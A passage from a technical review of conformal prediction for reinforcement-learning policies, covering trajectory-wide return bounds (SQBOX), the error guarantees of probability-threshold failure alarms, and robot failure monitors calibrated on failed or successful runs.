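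Guyer and Dietterich did not simulate an alarm at any threshold, so their results don't measure missed failures, false alarms or how early a warning would come. The StarCraft task would suit such a test because the reinforcements arrive at a known step and there is little time left to help.

Both policies were hand-written. The theorems apply equally to a learned policy that no longer changes, but its failures might be harder to predict from the state, which would make the estimates less informative. Guyer and Dietterich used only forests as quantile models and suggest trying linear quantile regression and neural networks. They would also like a method that guarantees the accuracy of the estimates at all steps together, as Dietterich and Hostetler had for prediction intervals.

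### Bounding the whole trajectory

Before an episode begins, Dietterich and Hostetler's method uses the starting state to predict a lower and an upper limit for the cumulative reward at every step. The method guarantees that the cumulative reward stays between them at all steps with probability $1-\delta$.

One way to get this is to compute a separate interval for each step and divide the allowed miss rate among them (a Bonferroni correction). For a 90% guarantee over the river's 50 steps, each interval would need 99.8% coverage, and a conformal interval at that level is finite only with at least 499 calibration episodes. The intervals would also be wider than necessary, because an episode that costs too much at step 20 usually still costs too much at step 21. In Dietterich and Hostetler's tests on simulated ten-dimensional data, Bonferroni intervals at the 80% level were 33% wider than those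 from a joint method when every pair of dimensions had a correlation of 0.9.

Their method for policies is called SQBOX, short for "scaled quantile box". It works as follows:

1. On the training episodes, fit a lower and an upper quantile of the cumulative reward $b_t$ at each step $t$, using only the starting state as input.
2. For each calibration episode $i$, compute the exceedance $x_{i,t}$, the amount by which the cumulative reward falls outside the two quantiles at step $t$. It is zero if the reward is between them.
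3. On a small part of the calibration set (100 episodes in the experiments), compute the typical size of the exceedances at each step, $\hat\sigma_t$.
4. For each of the other calibration episodes, divide every exceedance by $\hat\sigma_t$ and keep the maximum over time, $c_i = \max_t x_{i,t}/\hat\sigma_t$.
5. Sort these maxima. If there are $n'$ of them, take the one in position $\lceil(1-\delta)(n'+1)\rceil$ and call it $\beta$.
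6. For a new episode, lower the lower quantile and raise the upper quantile by $\beta\hat\sigma_t$ at each step.

Suppose there are three steps with typical exceedances of 2, 4 and 5, and a calibration episode has exceedances of 1, 6 and 0. The scaled values are 0.5, 1.5 and 0, so the episode's score is 1.5. If $\beta$ is 2, the limits move outward by 4, 8 and 10, so steps where the quantiles tend to miss by more get a larger correction.

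Taking the maximum gives each episode a single score, however many steps it has. The episodes are exchangeable, so their scores are exchangeable too, and the usual ranking argument applies. A new episode whose score is at most $\beta$ stays within the limits at every step.

Unlike CQR, SQBOX can only widen the predicted quantiles, because an exceedance is never negative. Dietterich and Hostetler therefore start from fairly narrow quantiles. Wide quantiles would also leave most exceedances at zero, which would make the estimates of $\hat\sigma_t$ poor.

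They also tested a more cautious version, SQBOXCI. As with any conformal method, SQBOX's coverage depends on which calibration set is drawn. In a simulation with 1,000 trials per setting, the standard conformal estimate of a quantile was below the true value about half the time. SQBOXCI replaces $\beta$, which estimates a quantile, with an upper confidence bound on that quantile. For a 90% guarantee, SQBOXCI is meant to cover at least 90% of episodes for at least 90% of calibration sets.

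### Coverage in sixteen settings

Dietterich and Hostetler tested each method at four miss rates (20%, 10%, 5% and 1%) with four sizes of training and calibration set (250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 episodes each). They used 5,000 test episodes. A method reached the target in a setting if the upper end of a 99% confidence interval for its coverage was above the requested level. This standard is lenient, since a measured coverage of 89% passes when 90% is requested.

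| Method | River | StarCraft |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression alone | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| SQBOX | 16 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| SQBOXCI | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

Earlier slides by Dietterich and Hostetler give slightly different StarCraft counts of 2, 5 and 14.

Plain quantile regression predictably failed because its limits are set for the right coverage at each step separately. Even with perfect quantiles, too many episodes would fall outside the limits at some point. The comparison therefore shows that limits for a whole trajectory need a joint correction across steps. Whether calibration improves a forest's estimates at a single step remains untested.

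SQBOX passed in 6 of the 16 settings, which is a poor result but consistent with its theorem, because the theorem averages over calibration sets. A rough calculation based on the chance variation in coverage suggests that SQBOX should pass in about 12 settings on average. However, the settings probably share many episodes, so one unlucky draw can cause several failures. A lucky draw can also help produce the 16 passes in the river task.

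The StarCraft rewards were whole numbers, so many scores were again tied, and some intervals meant to cover 90% or 95% of episodes covered 98%. Dietterich and Hostetler fixed this by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the rewards.

The intervals were often wide. For a battle of 18 Blue units against 6 Red, the 90% interval for the final return ran from −6 to +14, and for 6 against 5 it ran from −6 to +12. These forecasts come before anyone knows how many reinforcements Red will get.

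In the unlucky river run described earlier, the cost went outside the limits at step 6. Dietterich and Hostetler suggest that a future method could predict such a violation by about step 3.

Another method left the predicted quantiles uncorrected and gave the user a bound on the total exceedance over the episode. With a confidence bound added, it reached the target coverage in all 16 settings on both tasks. For the river, the exceedance bounds were below 10 at miss rates of 5% and higher, but ranged from 22 to 414 at 1%. Total costs are typically in the tens, so a bound in the hundreds is of little use to a manager.

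### Where the violations fell

Even with a 90% guarantee over all battles, episodes from some starting states can go outside the limits much more than 10% of the time. To look for such states, Dietterich and Hostetler grouped the test episodes by starting state and tested whether the share of each group that went outside the 90% limits was significantly above 10%. They used SQBOXCI with the largest training and calibration sets.

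In StarCraft, the violations were concentrated in battles where Blue greatly outnumbered Red. Blue had at least 10 more units than Red in 21 of the 96 starting states. The violation rate was above 10% in 18 of these states, and significantly so in 13. If all the true rates were 10%, only about one of the 21 should have passed the test by chance. Averaging the rates that Dietterich and Hostetler report for individual states gives:

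| Starting states | Number | Average violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blue ahead by 10 or more units | 21 | 20.4% |
| All others | 75 | 7.4% |
| All | 96 | 10.2% |

The overall miss rate is almost exactly what the user requested, but it combines one group of battles with twice that rate and a larger group with a lower rate. The highest rate, 37.7%, was for 20 Blue units against 7 Red. No battle with 13 Blue units against 5, 6 or 7 Red went outside the limits. A commander with 20 units who assumed the 90% applied to the coming battle would be badly misled.

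The correction cannot remove the forest's errors in lopsided battles, because it adds the same margins in every starting state and only the forest's quantiles depend on the start. Dietterich and Hostetler do not explain why the forest did badly there. One plausible reason is that forests average over similar training episodes. For a battle with 20 Blue units, those episodes all have 20 or fewer, which would pull the forecast toward weaker Blue teams. The violation rate was also high, at 25.5%, in the opposite corner of the range, where 5 Blue units faced 10 Red.

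The violation counts include both returns above the upper limit and returns below the lower one. When Blue has a large advantage, some of the violations may be victories that were bigger than predicted.

The river task showed little clustering. Dietterich and Hostetler grouped its starting states by the number of native trees and tamarisks, which gives 36 combinations. Only two had significantly more than 10% of their episodes go outside the limits, about as many as chance would produce. One was two natives and two tamarisks, with a rate of 12.8%. The other was a river full of native trees, where all three test episodes went outside the limits. Three episodes are very few, but the limits may well be too tight there. A start with seven native trees has a probability of 1 in 2,187, so a training set of 2,000 episodes contains about one.

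Counting trees also ignores their position, although a tamarisk at the top of the river is a bigger threat than one at the bottom. If the limits failed mostly for upstream invasions, averaging over all positions would hide those failures. Dietterich and Hostetler conclude that the river's limits are a good approximation to limits that hold in each state, but their check supports this only for states grouped by number of trees.

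No method can guarantee the right coverage in every state without further assumptions, so a check like this is the practical alternative. Dietterich and Hostetler warn in their slides that the stated guarantee is misleading if the failures are concentrated in one region. If a check finds such a region, they propose calibrating it separately. In StarCraft, the 21 lopsided starting states would supply about 440 of 2,000 calibration episodes, which is enough for a 90% guarantee within that group. Since the test failures revealed the region, confirming that the split works would require new episodes.

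Guyer and Dietterich published no such table for inverse PCQR. They used the same two tasks and the same type of model, so their estimates could have similar errors in lopsided battles. A low ECE does not rule this out, because errors in lopsided and even battles can cancel within a bin.

### Later work

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication or application of inverse PCQR. Work on related problems has filled some of the gaps in the experiments, though with different methods.

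Gan and colleagues cite Dietterich and Hostetler as early work on conformal prediction for policies. Their experiments include Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. The policy they use there follows learned behaviour 20% of the time and otherwise acts at random. The conformal intervals again covered close to 90% of returns.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues estimate the probability of success throughout an episode for neural-network robot policies learned from images and language instructions. They define success as a return above a threshold, a one-sided version of Guyer and Dietterich's target. Their method trains each estimate partly on the estimate at the next step. It achieved lower Brier scores than predictors trained only on the final result, but it has no conformal guarantee. In *Conformal Preemption of Failures in Sequential Decision-Making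 Agents*, Katz, Braimah and colleagues (2026) do test alarms, including their warning time and false-alarm rate.

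## What an alarm at a probability threshold guarantees

A user who relies on the alarm needs to know how many failures it will miss and how often it will go off when the policy would have reached its target. Guyer and Dietterich proposed the alarm, but their theorems are about the probability estimates it uses. Theorem 2 implies a limit on missed failures but no useful limit on false alarms. They do not state the limit on missed failures, so it is derived below.

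### The rule and three ways to count its errors

At each step $t$, the agent computes the lower bound $p^-$ on the probability of reaching the target. It alerts the user at the first step where

$$p^- < 1-\alpha.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the largest failure probability the user will accept without hearing about it. A contract at 0.99 has $\alpha = 0.01$. Call an episode silent if the alarm never goes off in it. Three error rates matter, and each has a different denominator:

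- **Missed failures:** the share of all episodes that are silent and miss the target.
- **Failures after silence:** the share of silent episodes that miss the target.
- **False alarms:** the share of successful episodes in which the alarm goes off.

All three rates assume that the policy runs to the end regardless of the alarm. Theorem 2 limits only the first rate, but a user who hears "alarm at 0.95" will probably think of the second and assume that at least 95% of silent episodes succeed.

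### At most α for a one-sided target

Suppose the target is a return of at least $c$, such as a cap on the river's cost. Consider a single step.

1. Let $k$ be the number of calibration ranks below $\hat F(c \mid x)$. For a one-sided target the lower bound is $(n-k)/(n+1)$, so the agent is silent only if $k + 1 \le \alpha(n+1)$.
2. If the episode fails, its outcome $y$ is below $c$. Since $\hat F$ never decreases, the rank of $y$ is no higher than $\hat F(c \mid x)$, and at most $k$ calibration ranks lie below it.
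3. The calibrated CDF at the outcome is therefore at most
$$\frac{k}{n+1} + \frac{1}{2n+2} \;\le\; \alpha - \frac{1}{2n+2}.$$
4. By Theorem 2, this happens with probability at most $\alpha$.

So episodes that have no alarm at this step and then fail make up at most a fraction $\alpha$ of all episodes. If the agent compares its estimate, instead of the lower bound, with the alarm level, the limit is $\alpha + 1/(2n+2)$. With 2,500 calibration episodes, the extra term is 0.0002.

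The argument does not depend on how $c$ was chosen, so the user can pick the target after seeing the starting state, and the agent can shift it by the reward already earned. This is consistent with Guyer and Dietterich's warning that their guarantee does not hold for specific interval bounds, because the warning is about whether the estimate is accurate at $c$, and the derivation only needs a failed outcome to rank no higher than $c$.

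Like Theorem 2, the derivation assumes that no two ranks are equal. If ties are possible, the agent can preserve the limit by counting the ranks at or below $\hat F(c \mid x)$ in the first step, but it will then raise more alarms.

### At most 2α for a two-sided target

When the target is an interval, an episode can fail by landing below or above it. The alarm stays silent only if $k^+ - k^- - 1 \ge (1-\alpha)(n+1)$, which means that few calibration ranks lie below the target and few lie above it. The argument above then applies to each end separately, so silent failures on each side make up at most $\alpha$ of all episodes, and at most $2\alpha$ in total.

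It is tempting to think that the factor of two is slack in the proof, because in any one episode the two tails share a single allowance of $\alpha$. But some episodes can use the whole allowance at the low end and others at the high end. Suppose the target is 0 to 100 and two kinds of episode are equally common:

| | Kind A | Kind B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's forecast | Uniform from −5 to 95 | Uniform from 5 to 105 |
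| Model's probability of success | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Actual return, 90% of the time | Uniform from 0 to 90 | Uniform from 10 to 100 |
| Actual return, 10% of the time | Uniform from −5 to 0 | Uniform from 100 to 105 |

In kind A, ranks below 0.05 are twice as common as they should be, and ranks above 0.95 never occur. Kind B has the opposite errors. The pooled ranks are exactly uniform, so calibration leaves the estimates near 0.95. If the alarm level is slightly below 0.95 and the calibration set is large, the agent raises no alarm in almost all episodes, and 10% of them fail.

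A user who cares about only one end of a range should therefore state a one-sided target. If the river manager specifies a cost range when an upper limit is enough, the guarantee is half as strong.

### A 5% limit in 1,000 episodes

Suppose the policy misses a one-sided target in 200 of 1,000 episodes, and the alarm level is 0.95. At most about 50 of the failures can go unflagged, so the alarm catches at least 150. Theorem 2 does not say how many episodes are silent, however. It permits the following result:

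| | Reached the target | Missed the target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Alarm | 650 | 150 | 800 |

Only 5% of all episodes are missed failures, but a quarter of the episodes without an alarm fail. The alarm also goes off in 650 of the 800 successful episodes, a false-alarm rate of 81%. Episodes without an alarm therefore fail more often than those with one, 25% compared with 19%. In general, if the alarm stays silent in a share $s$ of episodes, the failure rate among them can be as high as $\alpha/s$.

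The limit of 50 missed failures is an average over calibration sets as well as new episodes, and an unlucky calibration set raises the number of missed failures in the whole batch. With 2,500 independent calibration episodes and the least favourable model, the number of missed failures in 1,000 new episodes has a mean of about 50 and a standard deviation of about 8. The standard deviation would be about 7 if only the new episodes varied.

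For a reliable policy, an alarm can satisfy the limit without catching any failures. If only 1% of episodes fail and $\alpha$ is 0.01, an alarm that never goes off satisfies it. To guarantee that the alarm catches 95% of these failures, the user would need $\alpha = 0.0005$. Even with a one-sided target, the agent would then need at least 1,999 calibration episodes before it could ever stay silent.

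### Checking at every step

The limit on missed failures needs no correction for repeated checks, even when an agent checks 57 times per battle. A failure is missed only if the alarm stays silent at every step, so a single check at any one of those steps would also have missed it. The limit for any one step therefore applies to the whole episode. If the user sets a different $\alpha$ at each step, the smallest one gives the limit.

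*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) uses the same reasoning. A person watches runs of a robot and stops each one when it becomes unsafe. Conformal prediction uses the final states of these runs to find a region that should contain at least $1-\varepsilon$ of future unsafe final states, and the robot alerts its user when it enters the region. An unsafe run with no alert must have ended outside the region, so the robot should miss at most $\varepsilon$ of unsafe runs.

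Feldman and colleagues limit the share of *unsafe* runs that go unflagged to $\varepsilon$, whereas Theorem 2 limits missed failures as a share of all runs. If a share $\beta$ of runs becomes unsafe, their limit is $\varepsilon\beta$ of all runs. With 200 failures in 1,000 runs and $\varepsilon = 5\%$, that is at most 10 missed failures on average, compared with 50 under Theorem 2. However, they guarantee an alert only by the time the robot is already in the unsafe state, while the limit from Theorem 2 holds at every step, including step 0.

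More checks increase false alarms. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains that anyone who monitors a statistic repeatedly and stops when it looks significant risks more false discoveries. Perfect probability estimates would not remove this problem. Suppose 1,000 episodes each start with a true success probability of 0.99, which then moves continuously until it reaches 0 or 1. On average, ten episodes fail. Each of them must pass through 0.95 on the way down, so an alarm at that level catches them all. But 95% of the episodes that touch 0.95 go on to succeed. The ten failures are the other 5%, so about 200 episodes touch the level and 190 of those alarms are false.

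*The Blown Lead Paradox* (2026) gives the exact formula for the mirror image of this problem, the highest win probability that a losing sports team reaches during a game. Turned around, the formula says that if an episode starts at $p_0$ and the alarm level is $q$, the share of successful episodes with a false alarm is

$$\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\cdot\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

For $p_0 = 0.99$ and $q = 0.95$, this share is 19%. For an autonomy contract with a threshold of 0.99 and a starting probability of 0.995, it is just under 50%. If the true probability can jump past the threshold, as it might when Red's reinforcements arrive, the share can only be lower. With a single check at step 0, neither example would produce any false alarms, but the agent would miss every failure.

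These alarms are false only in hindsight, because the risk really had risen to the level at which the user asked to be told.

### Why there is no limit on false alarms

The derivation for missed failures also gives a bound on false alarms, but the bound is too weak to be of much use. If the alarm goes off at a given step and the episode succeeds, the new rank must lie above roughly the lowest 5% of the calibration ranks, which is true of about 95% of all episodes. Theorem 2 is therefore consistent with false alarms in almost every episode. In the earlier example with two kinds of mistaken forecast, the agent raises false alarms this often even though no episode fails.

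Even when scores match true success rates, a threshold of 1% does not guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 99,000 of every 100,000 cases get a score of 0.005, the other 1,000 get a score of 0.5, and each score equals the success rate among the cases that receive it. A user who wants at most 1% false alarms might flag only cases with a score of 0.01 or less. The low-scoring group contains 495 successes and the other group contains 500, so this rule flags about half of all successes. The score gives the share of flagged cases that succeed, but the false-alarm rate is the share of successes that are flagged, which also depends on how common success is.

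Sadhuka and colleagues also tested calibrated scores on AI agents that answer questions and solve math problems in several steps. A second model scored each step, and they recalibrated its scores to match observed success rates. They raised an alarm when the recalibrated score fell below the requested false-alarm rate, but the actual false-alarm rate was still higher than requested in some tests. To control false alarms, a user has to calibrate the alarm directly on successful episodes.

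### Choosing the threshold from costs

A natural way to set $\alpha$ is to compare costs. Suppose an intervention costs $C$ and always prevents a failure that would cost $L$. If the probability of success is $p$, doing nothing has an expected cost of $(1-p)L$, so the user should intervene when

$$(1-p)\,L > C, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p < 1 - \frac{C}{L}.$$

The alarm's $\alpha$ is then $C/L$, the cost of intervening divided by the cost of failure. A contract at 0.99 suits a user whose failures cost 100 times as much as an intervention. If a manager can rescue a river programme for a twentieth of the cost of failure, the level should be 0.95.

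Medical researchers evaluate risk models in the same way, with treatment as the intervention. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, shows that treating only the patients a model flags is better than treating no one if and only if the event rate among flagged patients is above the threshold, and better than treating everyone if and only if the rate among unflagged patients is below it.

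The alarm in the table of 1,000 episodes passes the first test, because 19% of flagged episodes fail, which is above the 5% threshold. It fails the second, because 25% of silent episodes fail, which is also above the threshold. With $L = 20C$, the total cost in units of $C$ is 4,000 for never intervening, 1,800 for following the alarm and 1,000 for intervening every time. An alarm can stay within the limit on missed failures and still be worse than always sending help without a model.

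Hoessly notes an earlier result that estimates with correct frequencies do at least as well, on average, as either fixed strategy. Doing as well as a fixed strategy is a low bar, though. Take the earlier battles with 80% easy starts (98% success) and 20% hard starts (10% success), and let a failure cost ten times as much as an intervention, so that the alarm level is 0.9. For 1,000 battles:

| Estimates | Interventions | Failures | Total cost (in units of $C$) |
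|---|---|---|---|
| None; never intervene | 0 | 196 | 1,960 |
| 0.804 for every battle | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.98 for easy starts, 0.10 for hard ones | 200 | 16 | 360 |

The constant estimate has correct frequencies, but following it costs nearly three times as much as following the true probabilities. On the 800 easy battles, following it costs 800, while never intervening costs 160. The cost comparison applies to each battle individually, so it gives the right decision only if the estimate for that battle's state is on the same side of the threshold as the true probability.

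The estimate doesn't have to be accurate everywhere, because a user who intervenes below 0.9 will do so whether the estimate is 0.1 or 0.5. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* proves a related result: among all recalibrated versions of a risk score, a version gives the best decisions at a threshold if and only if it is calibrated at that threshold. But recalibration cannot separate an easy start from a hard one if the model gave both the same score. That takes a better model or more informative inputs, and no distribution-free method can guarantee the result in every state. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016) write in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* that strong calibration "occurs only in utopia" for medical risk models.

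Interventions also work less well as time runs out. If an intervention succeeds with probability $e$, the user should act when the failure probability exceeds $C/(eL)$. Suppose $L = 20C$, and new Blue units would save 80% of losing battles at step 15 but only 10% at step 25. The success probability that triggers an alarm should then fall from about 0.94 at step 15 to 0.5 at step 25. Keeping it at 0.94 would produce late alarms that aren't worth acting on.

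### How early a warning can come

Some failures have causes that arise only after the user would want a warning. Suppose Blue will reach its target unless Red receives at least ten reinforcements at step 14. The chance of Red receiving that many is about 9.3%, so the true probability of success is 0.907 at every earlier step, and no model can distinguish the battles that will succeed from those that will fail before then. With an alarm level of 0.9, a perfect agent stays silent until step 14, then raises the alarm in the battles that will fail. With a level of 0.95, it raises the alarm at step 0 in every battle, and more than nine in ten of these alarms are false.

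The limit on missed failures still holds before step 14, but only because the agent must raise false alarms to meet it. If every battle were of this kind and $\alpha$ were 5%, the agent could stay silent at step 0 in at most about 54% of them, since 9.3% of the silent ones would fail.

Whether to wait depends on how well a later intervention would work. With $L = 20C$, the cost comparison favors intervening at step 0, which costs 1,000 units for 1,000 battles. If the user waits until step 15 and an intervention still works 80% of the time, about 93 battles need one and about 19 of those fail anyway, for a total cost of roughly 465 units. The cost comparison doesn't include this option because it only compares acting now with never acting.

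In the river task, a single tree death can decide a close episode at any step, so a specific warning can come no earlier than the step after the death. If the target is a cap on cost, a warning is useless once the total passes the cap, because the total can't fall and the episode has already failed.

Users therefore need to specify a deadline as well as a threshold. *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms* (2026) does this for tokamaks, experimental fusion reactors in which the plasma can suddenly become unstable. An alarm counts only if it comes at least 40 milliseconds before the disruption, and the study keeps this deadline separate from how far ahead the model learns to predict. The limit from Theorem 2 suits such a deadline. If help must be on its way by step 15, applying the limit at that step ensures that at most $\alpha$ of all episodes have no alarm by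 then and fail later. Failures whose first alarm comes after step 15 still count toward this limit.

Experiments with other warning systems show that alarms often come late. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) studied robots controlled by neural networks that take images and written instructions as input. The study restarted runs from intermediate points to estimate the robot's chance of recovering. Of the sudden spikes in predicted failure, 83% came when this chance was already 10% or lower. Each estimate used only four restarts, so the timing is approximate, but a user who waited for a spike would usually have been too late.

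Making an alarm more sensitive does not necessarily help. In *PaSBench-Video* (2026), AI models watched videos and had to warn of accidents. The more sensitive models gave more warnings, but the additional ones came before the risk was visible. When a first warning came after the risk appeared and before the accident, it left a median of 1.7 seconds, and 35% of these warnings left less than one second. *PaSBench-Video* attributes the most sensitive models' correct warnings largely to chance, because a model that warns constantly will sometimes be right.

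An average warning time can also mislead if it covers only the failures that an alarm caught. *ReAP* (2026) compared several failure monitors for robots and found that one with a longer average warning time detected relatively few failures. A monitor can have a long average warning time because it flags only the failures that are obvious from the start, such as when 5 Blue units face 10 Red, and misses those that chance decides later.

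## Alarms calibrated directly on successful or failed episodes

An alarm can use any score that tends to be higher before a failure, even if the score isn't a probability. The designer only has to choose the threshold at which the alarm goes off. Many alarm systems for robots work this way. Their users learn that something is probably wrong, but not how likely the run is to succeed.

Calibrating the alarm threshold on scores from failed episodes lets the designer limit the miss rate (the share of failures without an alarm), while using scores from successful episodes lets the designer limit the false-alarm rate. An alarm at a probability threshold, however, limits missed failures as a share of *all* episodes.

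### Setting the threshold from failures

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, designed an alarm for drivers. A computer in the car predicts where the surrounding vehicles will go and calculates how safe the situation will be, for example from the distance to the nearest vehicle. The prediction can be wrong, so the alarm compares it with the predictions for $M$ past situations that did turn out to be unsafe:

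1. Count the past unsafe situations that had a lower predicted safety than the new one. Call this number $N$.
2. Compute $q = (N+1)/(M+1)$.
3. Raise an alarm if $q \le 1-\varepsilon$.

The alarm stays silent only if the new situation looks safer than nearly all the past ones that went wrong. If new unsafe situations are exchangeable with the past ones, the miss rate is at most $\varepsilon + 1/(M+1)$ by the usual ranking argument.

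Suppose there are 30 past failures and the user wants a miss rate of at most 5%. The extra term is 3.2%, so $\varepsilon$ can be 1.8%. The alarm then stays silent only when the new situation looks safer than all 30 failures, which happens with probability 1/31 if the situation is unsafe.

A limit of $\varepsilon$ requires roughly $1/\varepsilon$ failures, or about 20 for a limit of 5%. With fewer, the alarm can meet the limit only by going off at random. Luo and colleagues prove that an alarm calibrated on $M$ failures and using only the order of the scores has a false-alarm rate of at least $1-(M+1)\varepsilon$. With nine failures and a 5% limit, at least half of all safe situations would set it off, however good the score is.

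They contrast this with the usual way of certifying a threshold, which gives a stronger guarantee, for example that with 95% confidence the threshold actually in use has a miss rate below 5%. They say this requires on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ failures, and their formula gives about 600 in this case. That formula is very loose when the miss rate is low. If failures are independent and the alarm stays silent only for situations that look safer than all $M$ past failures, its true miss rate exceeds 5% with probability $0.95^M$. This is 21% for 30 failures and just under 5% for 59, so the stronger guarantee needs about twice as many failures rather than the twenty times as many that their formula implies.

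For the driving experiment, Luo and colleagues used two public collections of recorded traffic, one with 952 scenes from Boston and Singapore and the other with about 16,000 from Lyft. They took one trajectory from each scene, because trajectories within a scene are related. An existing neural network predicted how the other vehicles would move. With only 50 to 70 unsafe examples for calibration, the average miss rate over 100 random splits stayed within its limit, and the false-alarm rate on the first collection was well below 1%.

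The miss rate on the Lyft data varied widely between individual splits. At a limit of 4%, its variance was 0.0019, which Luo and colleagues describe as very low. But that is a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, larger than the average miss rate. With about 50 failures for calibration and as many for testing, chance alone would produce nearly as much variation.

Luo and colleagues' second experiment used a simulated robot gripper. The score was a neural network's estimate of the probability that a grasp would succeed. With the miss-rate limit set at 5%, the alarm missed 5% of the failed grasps and went off for 11% of the successful ones. At 10%, it missed 10% and the false-alarm rate fell to 4%. When they replaced the score with random noise, the miss rate stayed within its limit, but the false-alarm rate rose to between 90% and 95%. Noise is distributed the same way for successes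 and failures, so an alarm that catches 95% of failures also goes off for about 95% of successes.

### From single situations to whole runs

Feldman and colleagues apply the idea to robot policies. Each recorded failure is the robot's state when a person stopped an unsafe run. The score is the distance from the robot's current state to the nearest recorded failure, so here a *low* score means danger.

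The threshold is based on the distance from each of the $N$ recorded failures to its nearest neighbour among the others. These distances are sorted from smallest to largest, and the threshold is the one in position $\lceil (1-\varepsilon)(N+1) \rceil$, which is the 21st for 25 failures and $\varepsilon = 20\%$. The alarm goes off when the robot comes within that distance of any recorded failure.

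Calibration data normally have to be kept out of the training set, but Feldman and colleagues prove that for this score each failure can be used for both training and calibration, which helps because there are so few failures. They also reduce false alarms by subtracting the distance to the nearest safe state from the score, so the alarm is less likely to go off where past runs were fine.

In their first experiment, a simulated drone flew to a goal past four obstacles that its controller did not know about, and it crashed in 52% of runs. With 25 recorded crashes and $\varepsilon = 20\%$, they tested the alarm on 50 new flights, and none ended in a collision. At the original crash rate, the guarantee would have allowed about five missed crashes. The alarm can miss fewer crashes than the guarantee allows because it also checks every state before the last.

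In the second experiment, a neural network steered the drone through a gate using camera images. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss the gate. In each of 20 repetitions, the researchers built the alarm from 30 of the stopped flights and 100 safe ones. The alarm's average miss rate again stayed within the limit.

Feldman and colleagues also tested ways for the drone to respond to a warning. When its planned path entered the suspected unsafe region, a backup controller steered it toward the path of an earlier safe flight. This cut the crash rate in the obstacle task from 52% to 14%. Forbidding the original controller to enter the region at all cut the rate only to 32%, with the crashes concentrated near the corners of obstacles. A permanent ban changes where the drone flies, so new crashes can no longer be predicted from where the old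 ones happened.

These methods all require failed episodes, and a reliable policy produces few. At a failure rate of 1%, it takes about 1,900 episodes to collect the 19 failures needed for a 5% limit on missed failures. An alarm at a probability threshold needs 1,999 episodes to catch 95% of the same failures, as calculated in the previous section. Neither approach has much advantage over the other if the designer can only run the policy and wait for failures.

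Calibrating on failures is easier when the designer can provoke them, for example in a simulator. Luo and colleagues compute their threshold from failures alone, and changing the proportion of unsafe examples made no real difference to their results. The provoked failures must resemble the ones that will occur in use.

### Setting the threshold from successes

Provoking failures can damage a robot or its surroundings, and a complex robot can fail in more ways than anyone can list. Many designers therefore calibrate on successful episodes alone:

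1. Run the policy, keep $M$ successful episodes and compute the score at every step.
2. Record the highest score in each episode.
3. Sort these $M$ maxima and use the one in position $\lceil (1-\delta)(M+1) \rceil$ as the threshold.

A new successful episode from the same source exceeds the threshold at some step with probability at most $\delta$. As in SQBOX, using the maximum makes this bound hold over the whole episode, however often the alarm checks.

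With 50 successes and a 5% limit on false alarms, the threshold is the 49th smallest of the 50 maxima. With ten successes, no finite threshold can guarantee a limit below 1/11, or about 9%. A designer who leaves out the "+1" and takes the 95th percentile of ten maxima should expect a false-alarm rate between 9% and 18%, rather than the stated 5%.

A constant threshold can also miss unusual scores at the start of a task. Scores often start low and vary more in the middle, so a threshold high enough for the middle is too high for the start. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, use a band that changes over time. They compute the mean score $\mu_t$ and a typical spread $\sigma_t$ at each step from 30% of the successful episodes. For each remaining successful episode, they find the largest value of $(s_t-\mu_t)/\sigma_t$, where $s_t$ is the score. They set $h$ to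 a high quantile of these maxima and use $\mu_t + h\sigma_t$ as the threshold. The band has the same kind of guarantee as the constant threshold, but splitting the successful episodes leaves fewer of them to determine $h$.

### A policy that keeps changing its mind

One such score measures how consistent a robot's plans are. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes STAC, an alarm for policies that plan several actions at a time. The robot carries out the first few actions and plans again, so successive plans overlap. STAC samples many plans each time and measures how much the overlapping parts differ. A robot that wavers between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right gets a high score. STAC adds up these differences over the run, so the total never falls and its final value is also its maximum.

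Agia set STAC's alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores from 50 successful runs in simulation. In one task, two robots had to close a box, sometimes of a size or shape the policy had not been trained on. STAC flagged 99% of the failed runs and 6% of the successful ones. Alarms that reacted to unfamiliar camera images did much worse with the altered boxes, because they went off in every successful run with those boxes.

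But some robots fail while behaving consistently, by standing still or confidently putting an object in the wrong place. STAC flagged only 44% of such failures. Agia therefore combined it with a vision-language model that uses video to assess whether the robot is making progress. Together they flagged 93%, while the false-alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points. The second monitor is slow, averaging 14 seconds per response with GPT-4o, but a robot that is standing still rarely needs an immediate response.

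Agia also tested both monitors on a real robot pushing a chair, with ten successful runs for calibration. STAC flagged eight of ten failures and one of ten successes. The combination flagged all ten failures, on average 9.6 seconds into the run, with no additional false alarms. Ten runs of each kind are too few to tell a false-alarm rate of 5% from one of 20%.

Calibrating on successful runs cannot limit the miss rate, because it only measures how high the score goes when nothing is wrong. Failed runs can score in the same range, as they did for the robots that failed confidently. If the score were pure noise, a 5% limit on false alarms would mean missing about 95% of failures, the reverse of Luo and colleagues' noise experiment. Agia acknowledges that a guarantee on detection would require calibrating on failed runs.

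### Earlier warnings without the guarantee

Running totals such as STAC's also depend on how long a run lasts. A successful run ends when the task is done, but a failed one usually continues to the time limit, so its total keeps growing. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) found in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that such totals detect failed runs late because they rely largely on run length.

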